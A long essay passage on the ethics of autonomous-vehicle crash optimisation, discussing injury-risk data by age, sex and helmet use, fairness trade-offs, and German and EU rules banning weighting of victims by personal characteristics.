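Crash researchers usually define a serious injury as one that scores at least 3 on a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) reports results from German crash data on the speed at which a collision with a passenger car carries a 10% risk of serious or fatal injury:

| Person | Median age in the data | Closing speed for a 10% risk |
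|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 46 | 18 mph |
| Cyclist | 39 | 27 mph |
| Motorcyclist | 37 | 30 mph |
| Car driver | 39 | 70 mph |

Closing speed is how fast the two approach each other, so the last row describes two cars meeting head-on at 35 mph each. The threshold also falls with age, to about 19 mph for a 65-year-old motorcyclist. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Tefft, 2013) found that in American crashes from the 1990s, a 70-year-old pedestrian was about as likely to die as a 30-year-old struck 11.8 mph faster.

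*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 more recent crashes. Its formula predicts a pedestrian's injury risk from the speed of impact, the height of the vehicle's front end, and the pedestrian's age and sex. A man hit at 25 mph by a car of median height has a predicted risk of serious or fatal injury of about 19% at age 30 and 50% at age 80.

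Suppose an AV must hit one of these two men at that speed. If every serious injury counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.19 for hitting the younger man and 0.50 for hitting the older man, so an AV that minimises harm would always hit the younger man. It would do this even though nobody has decided that older people matter more, and most Moral Machine visitors chose the opposite.

A different definition of severity would also be a way of "minimising harm", but it would reverse the result. Suppose the engineers count the years of life that an injury affects, and assume that the younger man has 50 years left and the older man 8 (invented figures). Hitting the younger man now scores 9.5 and hitting the older man 4, so the AV hits the older man.

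Minimising harm could also disadvantage children. Monfort and Mueller left out pedestrians under 16 because a child's height changes how a vehicle strikes them, and the German study left out children under 15. If an engineer applied the American formula to a six-year-old boy, his estimated risk would be about 10%, roughly half that of the 30-year-old, and the AV would steer towards him. This is partly an error of extrapolation, but perhaps not entirely, because the Road Safety Foundation also describes British data in which child pedestrians appeared less likely to die than older ones.

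The evidence on sex is weaker still. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, men were slightly less likely than women to suffer a serious or fatal injury but more likely to die. Both differences could easily be due to chance, yet a planner that copied the pedestrian formula would shift collisions between the sexes because of them. Goodall quotes a much larger analysis of American crashes, in which a woman driver was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age in the other car. In that analysis, a drunk driver was also twice as likely to die as a sober one, so a planner that used this figure would protect the drunk driver by putting the sober one at greater risk.

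Even the effect of age varies. In Northern Ireland, people aged 70 and over made up 14% of hospital admissions after road collisions but 25% of those with clinically serious injuries, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Clinically seriously injured MAIS3+ road casualties in Northern Ireland 1999-2024* (2026), so an older patient was about twice as likely as a younger one to have such injuries. In the Austrian data in *Are There Any Significant Differences in Terms of Age and Sex*, cyclists aged 60 and over had more than twice the odds of serious injury in a collision with a car, but age made no significant difference for pedestrians.

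AV developers study these differences too. In *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo calculated the impact speeds that carry a 10% risk of serious injury. These were about 21 mph for pedestrians and 30 mph for cyclists and motorcyclists, with lower thresholds for older people. The researchers propose these figures as a guide to safe speeds and do not suggest using them to choose between people.

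### When severity stands in for a group

Removing age from the severity model may not solve the problem, because a model trained on crash records may use other signs of frailty, such as a slow walk, a stoop or a walking frame, which are also signs of age. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) call this proxy discrimination and expect it to increasingly challenge laws that restrict the use of predictive traits. If a trait helps to predict the outcome, software without access to it will tend to rely on whatever correlates with it.

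This blurs the line between direct and indirect discrimination. A model with an input for age treats people differently because of their age, even if its purpose is to predict injuries. A model that uses only walking speed, with no input for group membership, may distribute collisions in almost the same way. The difference hardly matters to the person in the road, so rules that forbid the use of personal characteristics have to address proxies as well as named traits.

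### Two motorcyclists and one helmet

In Goodall's best-known example, an AV cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, who differ only in that one chose to wear a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so an AV that minimises harm hits that rider. Goodall expects many people to find this unfair because it targets the person who paid for safety.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 such events, each with a different pair of riders, and a collision kills a helmeted rider with probability 0.3 and an unhelmeted one with probability 0.5. If the AV hits the helmeted rider with probability *q*, that rider's risk of death is 0.3*q* and the other rider's is 0.5(1 − *q*). The two risks are equal when *q* = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

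| Rule | *q* | Helmeted deaths | Unhelmeted deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Weighted lottery for equal risk of death | 0.625 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 40 |

Economists call the extra harm that a fairer rule causes the price of fairness. Here, equalising the risk of death causes 7.5 more deaths than the minimum, an increase of a quarter. Deaths fall by 11.25 among helmeted riders and rise by 18.75 among unhelmeted ones. For any two risks of death *a* and *b*, with *a* the smaller, the price of fairness per event is *a*(*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*), which is zero when the two people are equally vulnerable.

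In the invented numbers, a helmet cuts the risk of death by 40%. The American road safety agency NHTSA cites research that estimates the reduction at between 22% and 42%. At 22%, a helmeted rider's risk would be 0.39, and equalising the risks would cause about 4.8 extra deaths per 100 events instead of 7.5.

Comparing how many people each rule would kill makes the trade-off visible, but which rule is right also depends on what "fair" means. A coin flip gives both riders the same chance of being hit, so the helmeted rider is still safer. The weighted lottery gives them the same chance of dying, which cancels the helmet's protection. Someone who thinks careful riders should benefit from their care would prefer the coin flip, even though it kills more people.

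Another objection to minimising harm is that riders might stop wearing helmets. A motorcyclist writing for Zócalo Public Square says he might leave his off if he knew that cars were programmed to hit helmeted riders. This would probably be a mistake. Suppose the AV chooses at random between equally protected riders. Taking off a helmet then helps most when the other rider is wearing one, because it cuts the risk of death from 15% to zero. In an ordinary crash, where the vehicle isn't choosing between riders, taking it off raises the risk from 30% to 50%, and ordinary crashes are surely far more common than such dilemmas.

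Riders may not do this calculation, and a news story about cars that target helmets could influence them more than the odds do. But helmet laws probably matter more. According to NHTSA's *Motorcycles*, 48% of the motorcyclists killed in 2024 in states without a universal helmet law were not wearing a helmet, compared with 11% in states with one. This weakens the incentive argument, but the complaint that the rule punishes people for protecting themselves does not depend on anyone changing their behaviour.

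### Whether to leave it to chance

The Open Roboethics initiative put the helmet case to readers of a robotics website. According to Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), 45% wanted the car only to brake, 3% wanted it to use a random number, and 30% thought it should be unable to detect helmets. Only 2% would have hit the helmeted rider and 10% the unhelmeted one. Yet 52% of participants in the same poll supported minimising overall harm as a general rule. The participants were self-selected, so the percentages are weak evidence of public opinion, but the contradiction suggests that people may approve of harm minimisation in general and object when they see who would be hit.

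A car that only brakes and cannot stop in time hits whoever is in front of it. Some groups may be there more often than others, so braking is not quite a lottery. A real lottery would need the software to draw a random number and steer accordingly. Its main advantage is that each person gets a chance of escaping, which matters if they all have an equal claim to be spared. It also prevents a fleet from hitting the same kind of person every time.

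More people would die if cars chose by lottery. The family of an unhelmeted rider could reasonably ask why the car drew lots when it could have reduced the risk of death. Few people would want a coin flip between hitting one person and hitting five, so supporters of lotteries have to say how large a difference in harm should override chance. Other road users would also find random swerves harder to anticipate than braking in a straight line.

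Lotteries are most defensible when two options are nearly tied. In the opening pedestrian and cyclist case, swerving beat braking by only 0.02, which is smaller than the error in any realistic severity estimate. A planner that always acts on such a gap will consistently burden one group for a benefit that may not exist. Drawing lots would avoid this pattern with almost no increase in expected harm, and so would a rule that the AV stays in its lane unless swerving is clearly better.

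### Liu's argument about identical software

A driver who hits the helmeted rider in an emergency has made one choice. Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the same choice becomes structural discrimination when a manufacturer programs it into thousands of cars. Human drivers respond to emergencies in different ways, so the harm they cause is spread across different people. AVs may run identical code, and even separately trained systems may behave similarly if they have similar goals and constraints. The harm then falls repeatedly on the people whom the rule disadvantages.

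Liu calls the result structural discrimination. Each decision may be defensible by itself, and the designers may have intended only to reduce harm, but the outcomes are skewed against a group. Writing for IEET, a technology think tank, John Danaher discusses the argument and likewise stresses that a designer's choice differs morally from a driver's. Liu thinks the wrong will be hard to recognise in law. American courts have required proof of discriminatory intent in cases about urban design, and software has no intent.

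Liu also worries about where crash optimisation could lead, and imagines manufacturers issuing an "immunity device" that makes AVs avoid its owner. This might seem tolerable if only a few important people had one. As more people acquired devices, the cars would need a ranking to choose between device owners, and people with the lowest status would absorb the collisions. That would be direct discrimination, which harm minimisation alone does not require. The example illustrates the risk of adding social value to the severity estimate.

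The argument might not hold if dilemmas are very rare. An article for the World Economic Forum (2018) notes that collisions resembling trolley problems never appear in the news, let alone in court decisions, and predicts that AVs will make them rarer. The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a human driver who swerves by reflex leaves no record of having made a choice. Liu accepts that engineers expect unavoidable crashes to be rare, but argues that they will never disappear.

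Whether that reply is enough depends on how many dilemmas AVs meet. Suppose an AV meets one every 100 million miles. Waymo's 220.6 million driverless miles would have produced about two, and nobody could find a pattern in two cases. But Goodall puts American traffic in 2009 at nearly 3 trillion miles. If AVs drove all of it, they would meet about 30,000 dilemmas a year. If one in a thousand were a helmet case, AVs that minimise harm would kill nine helmeted riders a year in those cases and no unhelmeted ones.

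If dilemmas were a hundred times rarer, such a helmet case would occur only about once every three years, and it would be an exaggeration to call this a structural pattern. A pattern by age would emerge sooner, because most pairs of people differ in age, while few pairs are made up of one motorcyclist with a helmet and one without. Liu's argument therefore holds only if the fleet is large, the trait often differs between the people at risk, and dilemmas are rare but not extremely rare.

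The argument is more convincing when applied to ordinary driving. Imagine an AV in the middle lane with a lorry on its left and a small car on its right. A collision with the lorry would do more damage, so the AV moves slightly to the right. Suppose this raises the chance of hitting the small car from 1 to 1.1 in a million. No driver would notice the difference, but over 10 billion such passes it would cause 1,000 extra collisions with small cars. The AV doesn't face a dilemma in any of these passes, but the extra collisions fall on owners of small cars, who are probably poorer on average than owners of large ones.

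Liu's contrast with human drivers also needs some qualification. Human drivers may share habits, such as protecting themselves first, and their collisions already injure pedestrians and older people disproportionately. Identical software at least makes a pattern easier to correct, as Liu acknowledges for hand-written rules. A company can change a rule across its whole fleet with one update, if someone has noticed the problem.

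### Vulnerability is different from worth

Defenders of harm minimisation can answer that severity measures how easily a person is injured, not what their life is worth. A planner that steers away from an 80-year-old because a collision would probably disable him gives his injuries the same weight as anyone else's. A homeless person and an executive get the same score if they are equally fragile. This makes harm minimisation morally different from the rankings in the dilemma studies.

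The rule also often helps people who need protection, because it favours pedestrians over car occupants and frail people over robust ones. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* describes an AV with one occupant that meets a bus in its lane on a cliff road. If the AV stays in the lane, there is roughly a 90% chance that the bus will go over the cliff, killing the driver and 30 passengers. To minimise harm, the AV should drive into the cliff wall, although this exposes its occupant to about a 10% risk of death and a substantial risk of serious injury.

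Berkey worries about manufacturers that would choose the bus to protect their customers. He expects AV users to be wealthier than other motorists at first, so always favouring them would shift risk onto people with less money. In that case, counting everyone's injuries equally would reduce the disadvantage. But Berkey thinks how fairly risk is distributed should count alongside reducing total harm, since even a low total can be distributed unfairly.

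Ignoring severity, however, would lead to more serious injuries. If an AV faced the choice between the 30-year-old and the 80-year-old 100 times, minimising harm would cause about 19 serious or fatal injuries, while a coin flip would cause about 35. Anyone who objects to the younger men being hit every time has to explain to the additional victims why dividing the collisions between the two groups was worth their injuries.

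This is a strong answer to the charge that harm minimisation treats some people as worth less, but a weaker one to the complaint about who bears the burden. The younger man may accept that nobody has insulted him and still object that the fleet will always hit people like him. The helmeted rider has an even stronger complaint, because wearing a helmet made her the target. The answer also assumes accurate estimates, but a group average can be badly wrong for a fit 80-year-old or a frail 30-year-old.

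### When the disadvantage is justified

Indirect discrimination can be justified if the rule serves an important purpose, achieves it, and burdens the disadvantaged group no more than necessary. The burden must also be proportionate to the benefit. Saving lives is important enough, so most disputes about AVs will concern the other conditions.

Giving cyclists more space than cars is easy to justify, because the difference in injury risk is large and well established, and drivers lose at most a few seconds. Adjusting for a pedestrian's sex is not justified on current evidence, because the data do not show reliably which way the adjustment should go. Using repair costs to choose which car to hit is also unjustified when the collision could injure people, because it gives priority to property and tends to direct collisions towards poorer owners.

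Deciding whether to hit the younger man instead of the older one is harder. The gap between a 19% and a 50% risk of serious injury is a serious reason to spare the older man, but the estimate has a wide margin of error. Monfort and Mueller's results are compatible with a roughly twofold to a more than tenfold increase in the odds of serious injury across the 50-year age difference. A cautious designer might have the AV choose by injury severity only when the difference is large and several data sets agree, and otherwise have it brake in its lane.

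In the helmet case, the benefit is also real, but there is a good reason to give it up. People need to be able to rely on protective equipment to make them safer, and a rule that puts them at greater risk for wearing it undermines that. If helmet dilemmas are as rare as they seem, ignoring helmets would lead to few extra deaths. This reasoning would not extend to a common situation in which ignoring such a difference led to hundreds.

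Engineers can often use knowledge of vulnerability without choosing between people. The Road Safety Foundation recommends operating speeds of no more than 10 mph around schools and hospitals, where pedestrians are especially vulnerable, and 20 mph in other places where cars mix with people on foot or on two wheels. An AV that follows this advice slows down for everybody, so it does not need to estimate anyone's age. The burden falls on its passengers, who arrive slightly later.

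## Rules that forbid choosing victims by personal characteristics

Slower driving prevents some dilemmas, but the software still has to handle the rest. Germany was the first country to legislate on this. Its parliament prohibited manufacturers from programming vehicles to choose victims by personal characteristics, but did not tell them whom a vehicle should hit. The European Union later did the same.

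### The German Ethics Commission's rules

The German law grew out of 20 rules that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up for the country's transport minister. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, chaired its 14 members. They included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the motoring club ADAC. None came from an organisation of pedestrians, cyclists or disabled people.

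The members wanted engineers to prevent dilemmas, for example with better brakes and by keeping AVs to roads they can handle. If harm is unavoidable, rule 7 requires the vehicle to damage property or hurt an animal rather than injure a person. The members pointed out that damage to property might mean an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a large city, but they kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

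Rule 9 forbids choosing between people based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, which means sacrificing one person to save others. Under the same rule, however, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". People who take part in creating a mobility risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

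The members explained in rule 8 that they were cautious because they thought nobody could program a decision between one human life and another in a way that was beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may later consider the circumstances and find the driver not culpable. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, traces this debate back to 1915, when the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and can only steer towards one person or another. Kohler asked whether the state could punish this driver, and answered "certainly not". But Kirchmair stresses that declining to punish someone for a split-second act is very different from instructing vehicles in advance to act the same way.

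### The 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft

The Commission took its ban on offsetting from a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The Aviation Security Act had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft that terrorists were about to use as a weapon. In February 2006 the court rejected this power, even if far more people would die on the ground. It held that the state would be treating the innocent people on board merely as a means of saving others.

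The Ethics Commission thought that programming an AV was different from the case of the hijacked aircraft because the engineer does not know who the victims will be. If a program reduces every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including the person the vehicle eventually hits. The members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which makes everyone safer but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Commission, made the same distinction in the TUM interview *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. He said that the hijacked aircraft contains real people whom we can identify, while general programming reduces casualties without classifying the victims beforehand.

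One weakness of the vaccination comparison is that nobody chooses which patient will react badly to a vaccine, whereas an AV's sensors locate a particular person and its planner steers towards them. The Aviation Security Act was also a general rule, which parliament passed before anyone could know who would be on the aircraft. If not knowing the victims in advance were enough to justify a rule, a law allowing aircraft to be shot down would also be acceptable if it made everyone slightly safer.

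The members refused to conclude from their argument that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. They classed every killing or serious injury by an AV as a wrong, even if the manufacturer had done everything reasonable and so was not liable. But they thought the answer might be different if several people were already in immediate danger and the only question was how many the vehicle could save. They could not agree on this and recommended further research.

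Much therefore depends on who counts as already in danger. In the opening example, the pedestrian is in the AV's path, but the cyclist is safe unless the AV swerves. If the exception covers only people already in the vehicle's path, the AV may not swerve into the cyclist, no matter how much this would reduce the total expected harm.

### What German and EU law require

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, requires an AV to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system, in Kirchmair's translation, "does not provide for further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), gives age, sex, and physical or mental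 constitution as examples of these characteristics, so the list is open and presumably includes ethnicity and social status.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical standards that fully automated vehicles must meet before they can be sold in the EU. In an unavoidable choice between risks to human life, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and vehicles that park themselves. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for self-parking systems but leaves the ban on such weighting unchanged.

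Germany also has a more detailed ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026. The four texts differ in what they cover:

| Text | Personal characteristics | Number of victims | Occupants and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission, rule 9 | No distinction | No offsetting, but programming that reduces injuries may be justifiable | People who create the risk must not sacrifice others |
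| Road Traffic Act, section 1e | No further weighting | No provision | No provision |
| German ordinance | Applies section 1e | No provision | Others must not rank below occupants |
| EU regulation | No weighting | No provision | Others must not rank below occupants |

Only the Ethics Commission dealt with numbers, and its rules are not binding. Kirchmair points out that the German parliament neither adopted the ban on offsetting nor required vehicles to save the greater number. A manufacturer therefore knows that its vehicle may not choose between two pedestrians by age, but not whether it should hit one pedestrian instead of three. Kirchmair thinks this gap is too large for the law to serve as a model for other countries, and argues that the state should not leave the decision to companies.

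### Equal worth, dignity and public justification

In *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?"), the legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) describes the worry that if the law allowed algorithms to decide between lives, people could take this as official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others. That idea conflicts with German constitutional law, which holds that all people have equal worth and that nobody may be reduced to a replaceable quantity. The programming would insult even people who never have a collision, because an older man, for example, would know every time he crossed the road that the vehicles around him were programmed to value his life less.

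Lütge bases the ban on human dignity. When the TUM interviewer asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, Lütge replied that nobody may program a vehicle to hit "the man with the walking frame" if in doubt. The interviewer objected that most drivers would probably make that choice. Lütge answered that a driver has a moral framework and makes a decision, while a programmer specifies in advance how a system will treat people.

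Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes focuses more on whether manufacturers could justify their programming to the public. In the Stanford HAI interview, he said he could imagine people being quite concerned if they thought AVs made decisions based on a person's worth to society. A rule that ignores worth is easier to defend to the people it puts at risk. A company that gave executives priority over homeless people would have to justify that choice to homeless people, and it is hard to think of a reason they should accept.

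These arguments are very strong against weighting by status, sex or ethnicity, because none of these affects how much a person has to lose. They are less decisive against weighting by age, because someone who would spare a child may believe that the child and the older person matter equally but that the child would lose more.

### Life-years and fair innings

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2004 that regulators should count the years of life a safety measure saves, rather than the number of lives. On this view, an AV that must kill either a 10-year-old or an 80-year-old should spare the child, who probably has about 70 years left. Sunstein denied that counting years of life discriminates against older people, because every old person was once young and would have benefited from the same policy then.

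The health economist Alan Williams defended a different argument, the "fair innings", in 1997. He held that everyone is entitled to roughly a normal lifespan, so people who have not yet had one have a stronger claim to help. The two arguments usually favour the same person, but they can conflict. If a 30-year-old has a terminal illness and two years to live, while a healthy 70-year-old has 15, counting life-years favours the 70-year-old and fair innings favours the 30-year-old. Counting life-years accurately would therefore require the vehicle to consider illness and disability, and to give less weight to the lives of people with shorter life expectancies.

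In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris discussed fair innings and set out an argument against using age to decide whom to save. On this argument, anyone who wants to go on living stands to lose everything they have, however long they have left, so an 80-year-old can value the rest of her life as much as a 20-year-old values his.

Sunstein's reply works better for a permanent policy than for a new one. If all AVs favoured the young from now on, today's children would be safer when young and less safe when old, and might gain overall. But people who are already 80 would bear the extra risk without having had the benefit. His reply also cannot justify preferring one sex or ethnic group, since people do not pass through sexes or ethnic groups as they pass through ages.

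The Ethics Commission's reasoning makes its ban on using age harder to defend. If a program is acceptable because it serves everyone's interests before anyone knows who the victims are, people who did not know their own age might well agree to favour children. The Commission would have to answer that dignity rules out the distinction even if everyone would agree to it, and in that case agreement in advance would not be enough to justify a program.

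For now, there is also a practical reason to ignore age. A camera cannot measure how many years someone has left to live, and it may mistake a short adult for a child. Ignoring age would also make little difference if vehicles very rarely have to choose between the life of a child and that of an older person. This argument would be weaker if such choices turned out to be common and vehicles could estimate age reliably.

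### Counting people without ranking them

A planner can count people without ranking them if *w*, the weight on a person's harm, does not depend on that person's characteristics. This fits the wording of the German and EU bans, which concern weighting by personal characteristics.

Philosophers disagree about whether the number of people saved should matter. John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers should not count by themselves. If five people die, no single person suffers five deaths, so Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five. T. M. Scanlon replied in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that this ignores the additional people. The lone stranger's claim balances the claim of one of the five, but a coin toss gives the same odds as if the other four were not there.

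Kirchmair makes a legal case for saving the greater number. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to take life and obliges them to act to protect it. If a vehicle could save more people and the law ignores this, Kirchmair argues, the state is letting people die. Most German legal scholars reject offsetting some lives against others because their constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and Iris Eisenberger reaches the same conclusion for Austria. Kirchmair thinks that the Convention at least does not forbid programming vehicles to save more people, and that other countries need not adopt the German view.

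The Commission accepted programming that reduces the number of injuries only if it lowers everyone's risk equally. This condition is demanding. Suppose that in each of 100 dilemmas an AV must hit either one person or a group of three, and that everyone it hits dies. The group is in the AV's lane in 50 of the dilemmas.

| Rule | Deaths among people alone | Deaths among people in groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
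| Stay in lane | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Hit the fewest people | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If everyone divides their time between travelling alone and in groups in the same way, a rule of hitting the fewest people halves everyone's risk. But some people, such as many cyclists, nearly always travel alone, and the rule would double their risk. Total risk would still fall by half, which many people would consider reason enough for the rule. However, the rule does not meet the Commission's condition, and it disadvantages a group without using any personal characteristic.

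The severity of injuries also matters, not only the number of people hurt. Lütge told TUM that a car should not fatally injure one person to avoid grazing several. He and other researchers went further in a committee report (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021, in *AI4People*), agreeing that AVs should be allowed to balance risks or estimated harm responsibly at any time. This would give designers more freedom than the Ethics Commission's ban on offsetting allows.

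### Whether a car may favour its occupants

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to protect a car's occupants. Kirchmair reports that a Mercedes representative once said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. Germany responded with a provision that lawyers call the "Mercedes rule". If an AV can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, for example by swerving onto the pavement to avoid an oncoming lorry, it must not rank those people's protection below that of its occupants.

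The EU regulation has a similar but broader rule, which applies whenever lives inside and outside the vehicle are at stake. For the planner, this means the weight on people outside must be at least as high as the weight on occupants. Neither text requires equal weights, so a manufacturer could give pedestrians priority.

The Ethics Commission held that nobody has a duty to give up their life for others merely because they are using a car, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. Lütge applied this to a car on a narrow road beside a steep drop when a child suddenly appears ahead. He said programmers may not send the driver over the edge, so the car can only brake as hard as possible, even if it still hits the child.

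This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that people who create a mobility risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The occupant chose to travel by car, while the child may only have been playing. One can answer that braking is an attempt to save the child, whereas driving over the edge would deliberately kill the occupant. That answer is less convincing if the alternative is a shallow ditch. If the child faces a 40% risk of death when the car brakes, and the occupant a 2% risk when it steers into the ditch, a car that stays on the road gives far more protection to the occupant than to the child.

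The EU rule probably requires the car to steer into the ditch, since otherwise it would subordinate the child's life to the occupant's. The German ordinance is less clear. Its specific duty to avoid collisions covers emergency braking and swerves that endanger nobody, including the occupants, so that duty does not require steering into the ditch. But the ordinance also requires the vehicle to weigh the risks to everyone affected and choose a suitable manoeuvre, which could mean that it must steer into the ditch.

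### The duty of care and the person who broke a rule

Gerdes's duty-of-care approach would settle many of these cases according to who created the conflict, without comparing the people or adding up their injuries. He and his collaborators at Ford started from the company's policy of always following the law. They studied the traffic code, appeal court decisions and judges' instructions to juries to find out whether the policy applied to automated driving and when an AV could ethically break a traffic rule.

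They concluded that an AV may break a traffic rule when necessary to avoid a collision, as long as it still takes due care of everyone else. In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerdes gives the example of a bicycle entering the AV's lane. If no traffic is approaching, the AV may cross the double yellow line to avoid the cyclist. If a car is approaching lawfully, the AV must stay on its own side, because it may not endanger an uninvolved person to spare someone else.

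The AV must still do all it can to avoid a cyclist who ran a red light, but she loses any claim to be saved at another person's expense. Gerdes thinks this gives people who follow the rules a simple assurance that they have nothing to fear from AVs. The vehicle also doesn't have to predict injuries in a fraction of a second, which he considers practically impossible.

The rule can lead to more deaths. If five people step into the road unlawfully and one person is standing on the pavement, the AV brakes but keeps heading towards the five. Gerdes accepts this, and adds that a manufacturer whose vehicle took one life to save five would probably face considerable liability. Critics can object that death is a disproportionate penalty for crossing against a signal. Gerdes can answer that this is not punishment, and that the rule only prevents the AV from shifting the danger to someone who did nothing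 to cause it.

That answer is convincing when the two dangers are similar, but less so when one is tiny. Suppose the cyclist who ran the red light will probably die unless the AV moves slightly into the next lane, where there is a 1% chance that it will scrape a car without injuring anyone. A careful human driver would move over. Every manoeuvre creates some risk for somebody, so "without endangering anyone else" has to mean "without creating more than a small risk". Engineers then have to decide how small, which requires weighing risks against one another, at least to some extent.

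The approach also depends on somebody having breached a duty. Gerdes recognises that collisions can result from a mechanical failure, a falling tree or a sinkhole. If an AV's brakes fail and it must hit one of two people who were both crossing lawfully, the duty of care gives no reason to hit one rather than the other.

A rule based on people's conduct rather than their personal characteristics can still disadvantage a group. A slow walker may start crossing on green and still be in the road when the signal changes. If the software treats everyone on the crossing then as a rule-breaker, it will shift risk towards older and disabled people. Designers could avoid some of this by recording when a person started to cross, and by never treating a small child as responsible for a conflict.

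### Proxies, children and cyclists

A ban on weighting by personal characteristics stops a company from writing "count people over 70 at half weight" into its planner. It is much less effective against proxies for age, such as the walking frame in Lütge's example. Equipment such as a helmet is probably not a personal characteristic either, so the German and EU bans would not clearly protect the helmeted motorcyclist.

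The phrase "provide for" is also ambiguous. A programmer who writes a weight for a personal characteristic into the code has plainly provided for it. But a neural network trained on human driving may have learned to brake slightly harder for some people than for others, although nobody intended or coded that preference. A court could hold the manufacturer responsible for the effect, or it could decide that the system "provides for" only what its designers specified.

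It is also unclear which categories the ban covers. "Cyclist" is probably not a personal characteristic, because it only describes how someone is travelling at the moment. "Child" refers to age, which the German government expressly listed. Yet the European Commission also wrote in its regulation that a vehicle's strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions "should" take road users' vulnerability into account. A vehicle can hardly do this for children if it is not allowed to identify them as children.

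One way to reconcile the two provisions is to separate prevention from choice. The vehicle may slow down or leave more space because a child is near, but once it can no longer avoid endangering one life or another, it must ignore age. That moment is hard to identify, because passing a child on a bicycle while a car approaches always involves some small risk to both lives. If that risk already counts as an unavoidable choice between lives, the ban would forbid giving the child extra room because of her age, which nobody can have intended.

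Under another reading, the law would forbid different weights but allow different severity estimates. In the earlier choice between a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, the planner could then use their different injury risks and would always hit the younger man. If the law also forbids severity estimates based on age, the planner must assign both men the same severity and choose on some other basis, such as staying in its lane. The German government's reference to physical constitution supports the stricter reading, because frailty is part of a person's constitution. The EU provision on vulnerability supports the more permissive one.

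The ministry's ordinance lets Germany's vehicle authority demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms. An inspector could use this to find a weight or a severity formula that depends on age. A planner with no category for age would pass the inspection, even if it hit older pedestrians more often.

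## The case for requiring equal safety, and the objections

Finding out whether a vehicle hits one group more often than others requires counting injuries. A requirement of equal safety therefore applies to results rather than code, and it is met when the risk from AVs is spread fairly among road-user groups. The European Commission's expert group made a detailed proposal of this kind in 2020.

### What the European expert group recommended

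Jean-François Bonnefon, a psychologist who had worked on the Moral Machine, chaired the 14-member group, which included philosophers, lawyers and transport engineers. Germany's Ethics Commission had mostly told manufacturers what not to do in a dilemma. Bonnefon's group also wanted to say what should be done, and three of its 20 recommendations together amount to a requirement of equal safety.

Recommendation 1 requires, as a minimum, that AVs not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving. It also requires that no category of road user face more risk from AVs than from conventional driving, which is the no-group-worse condition. Cleaner air or lighter traffic cannot make up for extra injuries. The recommendation applies separately to each new model and software update, so a company cannot offset a version that endangers cyclists with another that protects them.

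Recommendation 5 concerns existing inequalities. Researchers would use collision statistics to find out which groups suffer too much harm for the time they spend on the road, and manufacturers would adjust their vehicles to reduce the largest disparities. The members illustrate this with cyclists. Suppose cyclists account for 4% of the hours people spend on the road but 16% of the deaths (invented figures), and that many of those deaths involve cars. Policymakers could then require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce the harm cyclists suffer relative to the time they spend on the road. An AV might slow down when it detects a cyclist, or give the cyclist more room even if that leaves less for someone in a sturdier vehicle.

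The members insist that this "would not amount to giving greater value to the safety of cyclists". It would correct an inequality that human drivers have partly caused. In *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, the group's rapporteur, Santoni de Sio (2021), stresses that vulnerable road users should be as safe as everyone else, not safer.

The group suggests that young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight, who may not notice a quiet electric car, could also need extra protection. This would apply only if AVs can detect these people reliably and they suffer high harm relative to their exposure. Protecting them also must not raise the total harm to another group of road users above its current baseline. Car occupants may therefore have to give up part of the safety improvement that AVs could have brought them, but they must not end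 up less safe than they are today.

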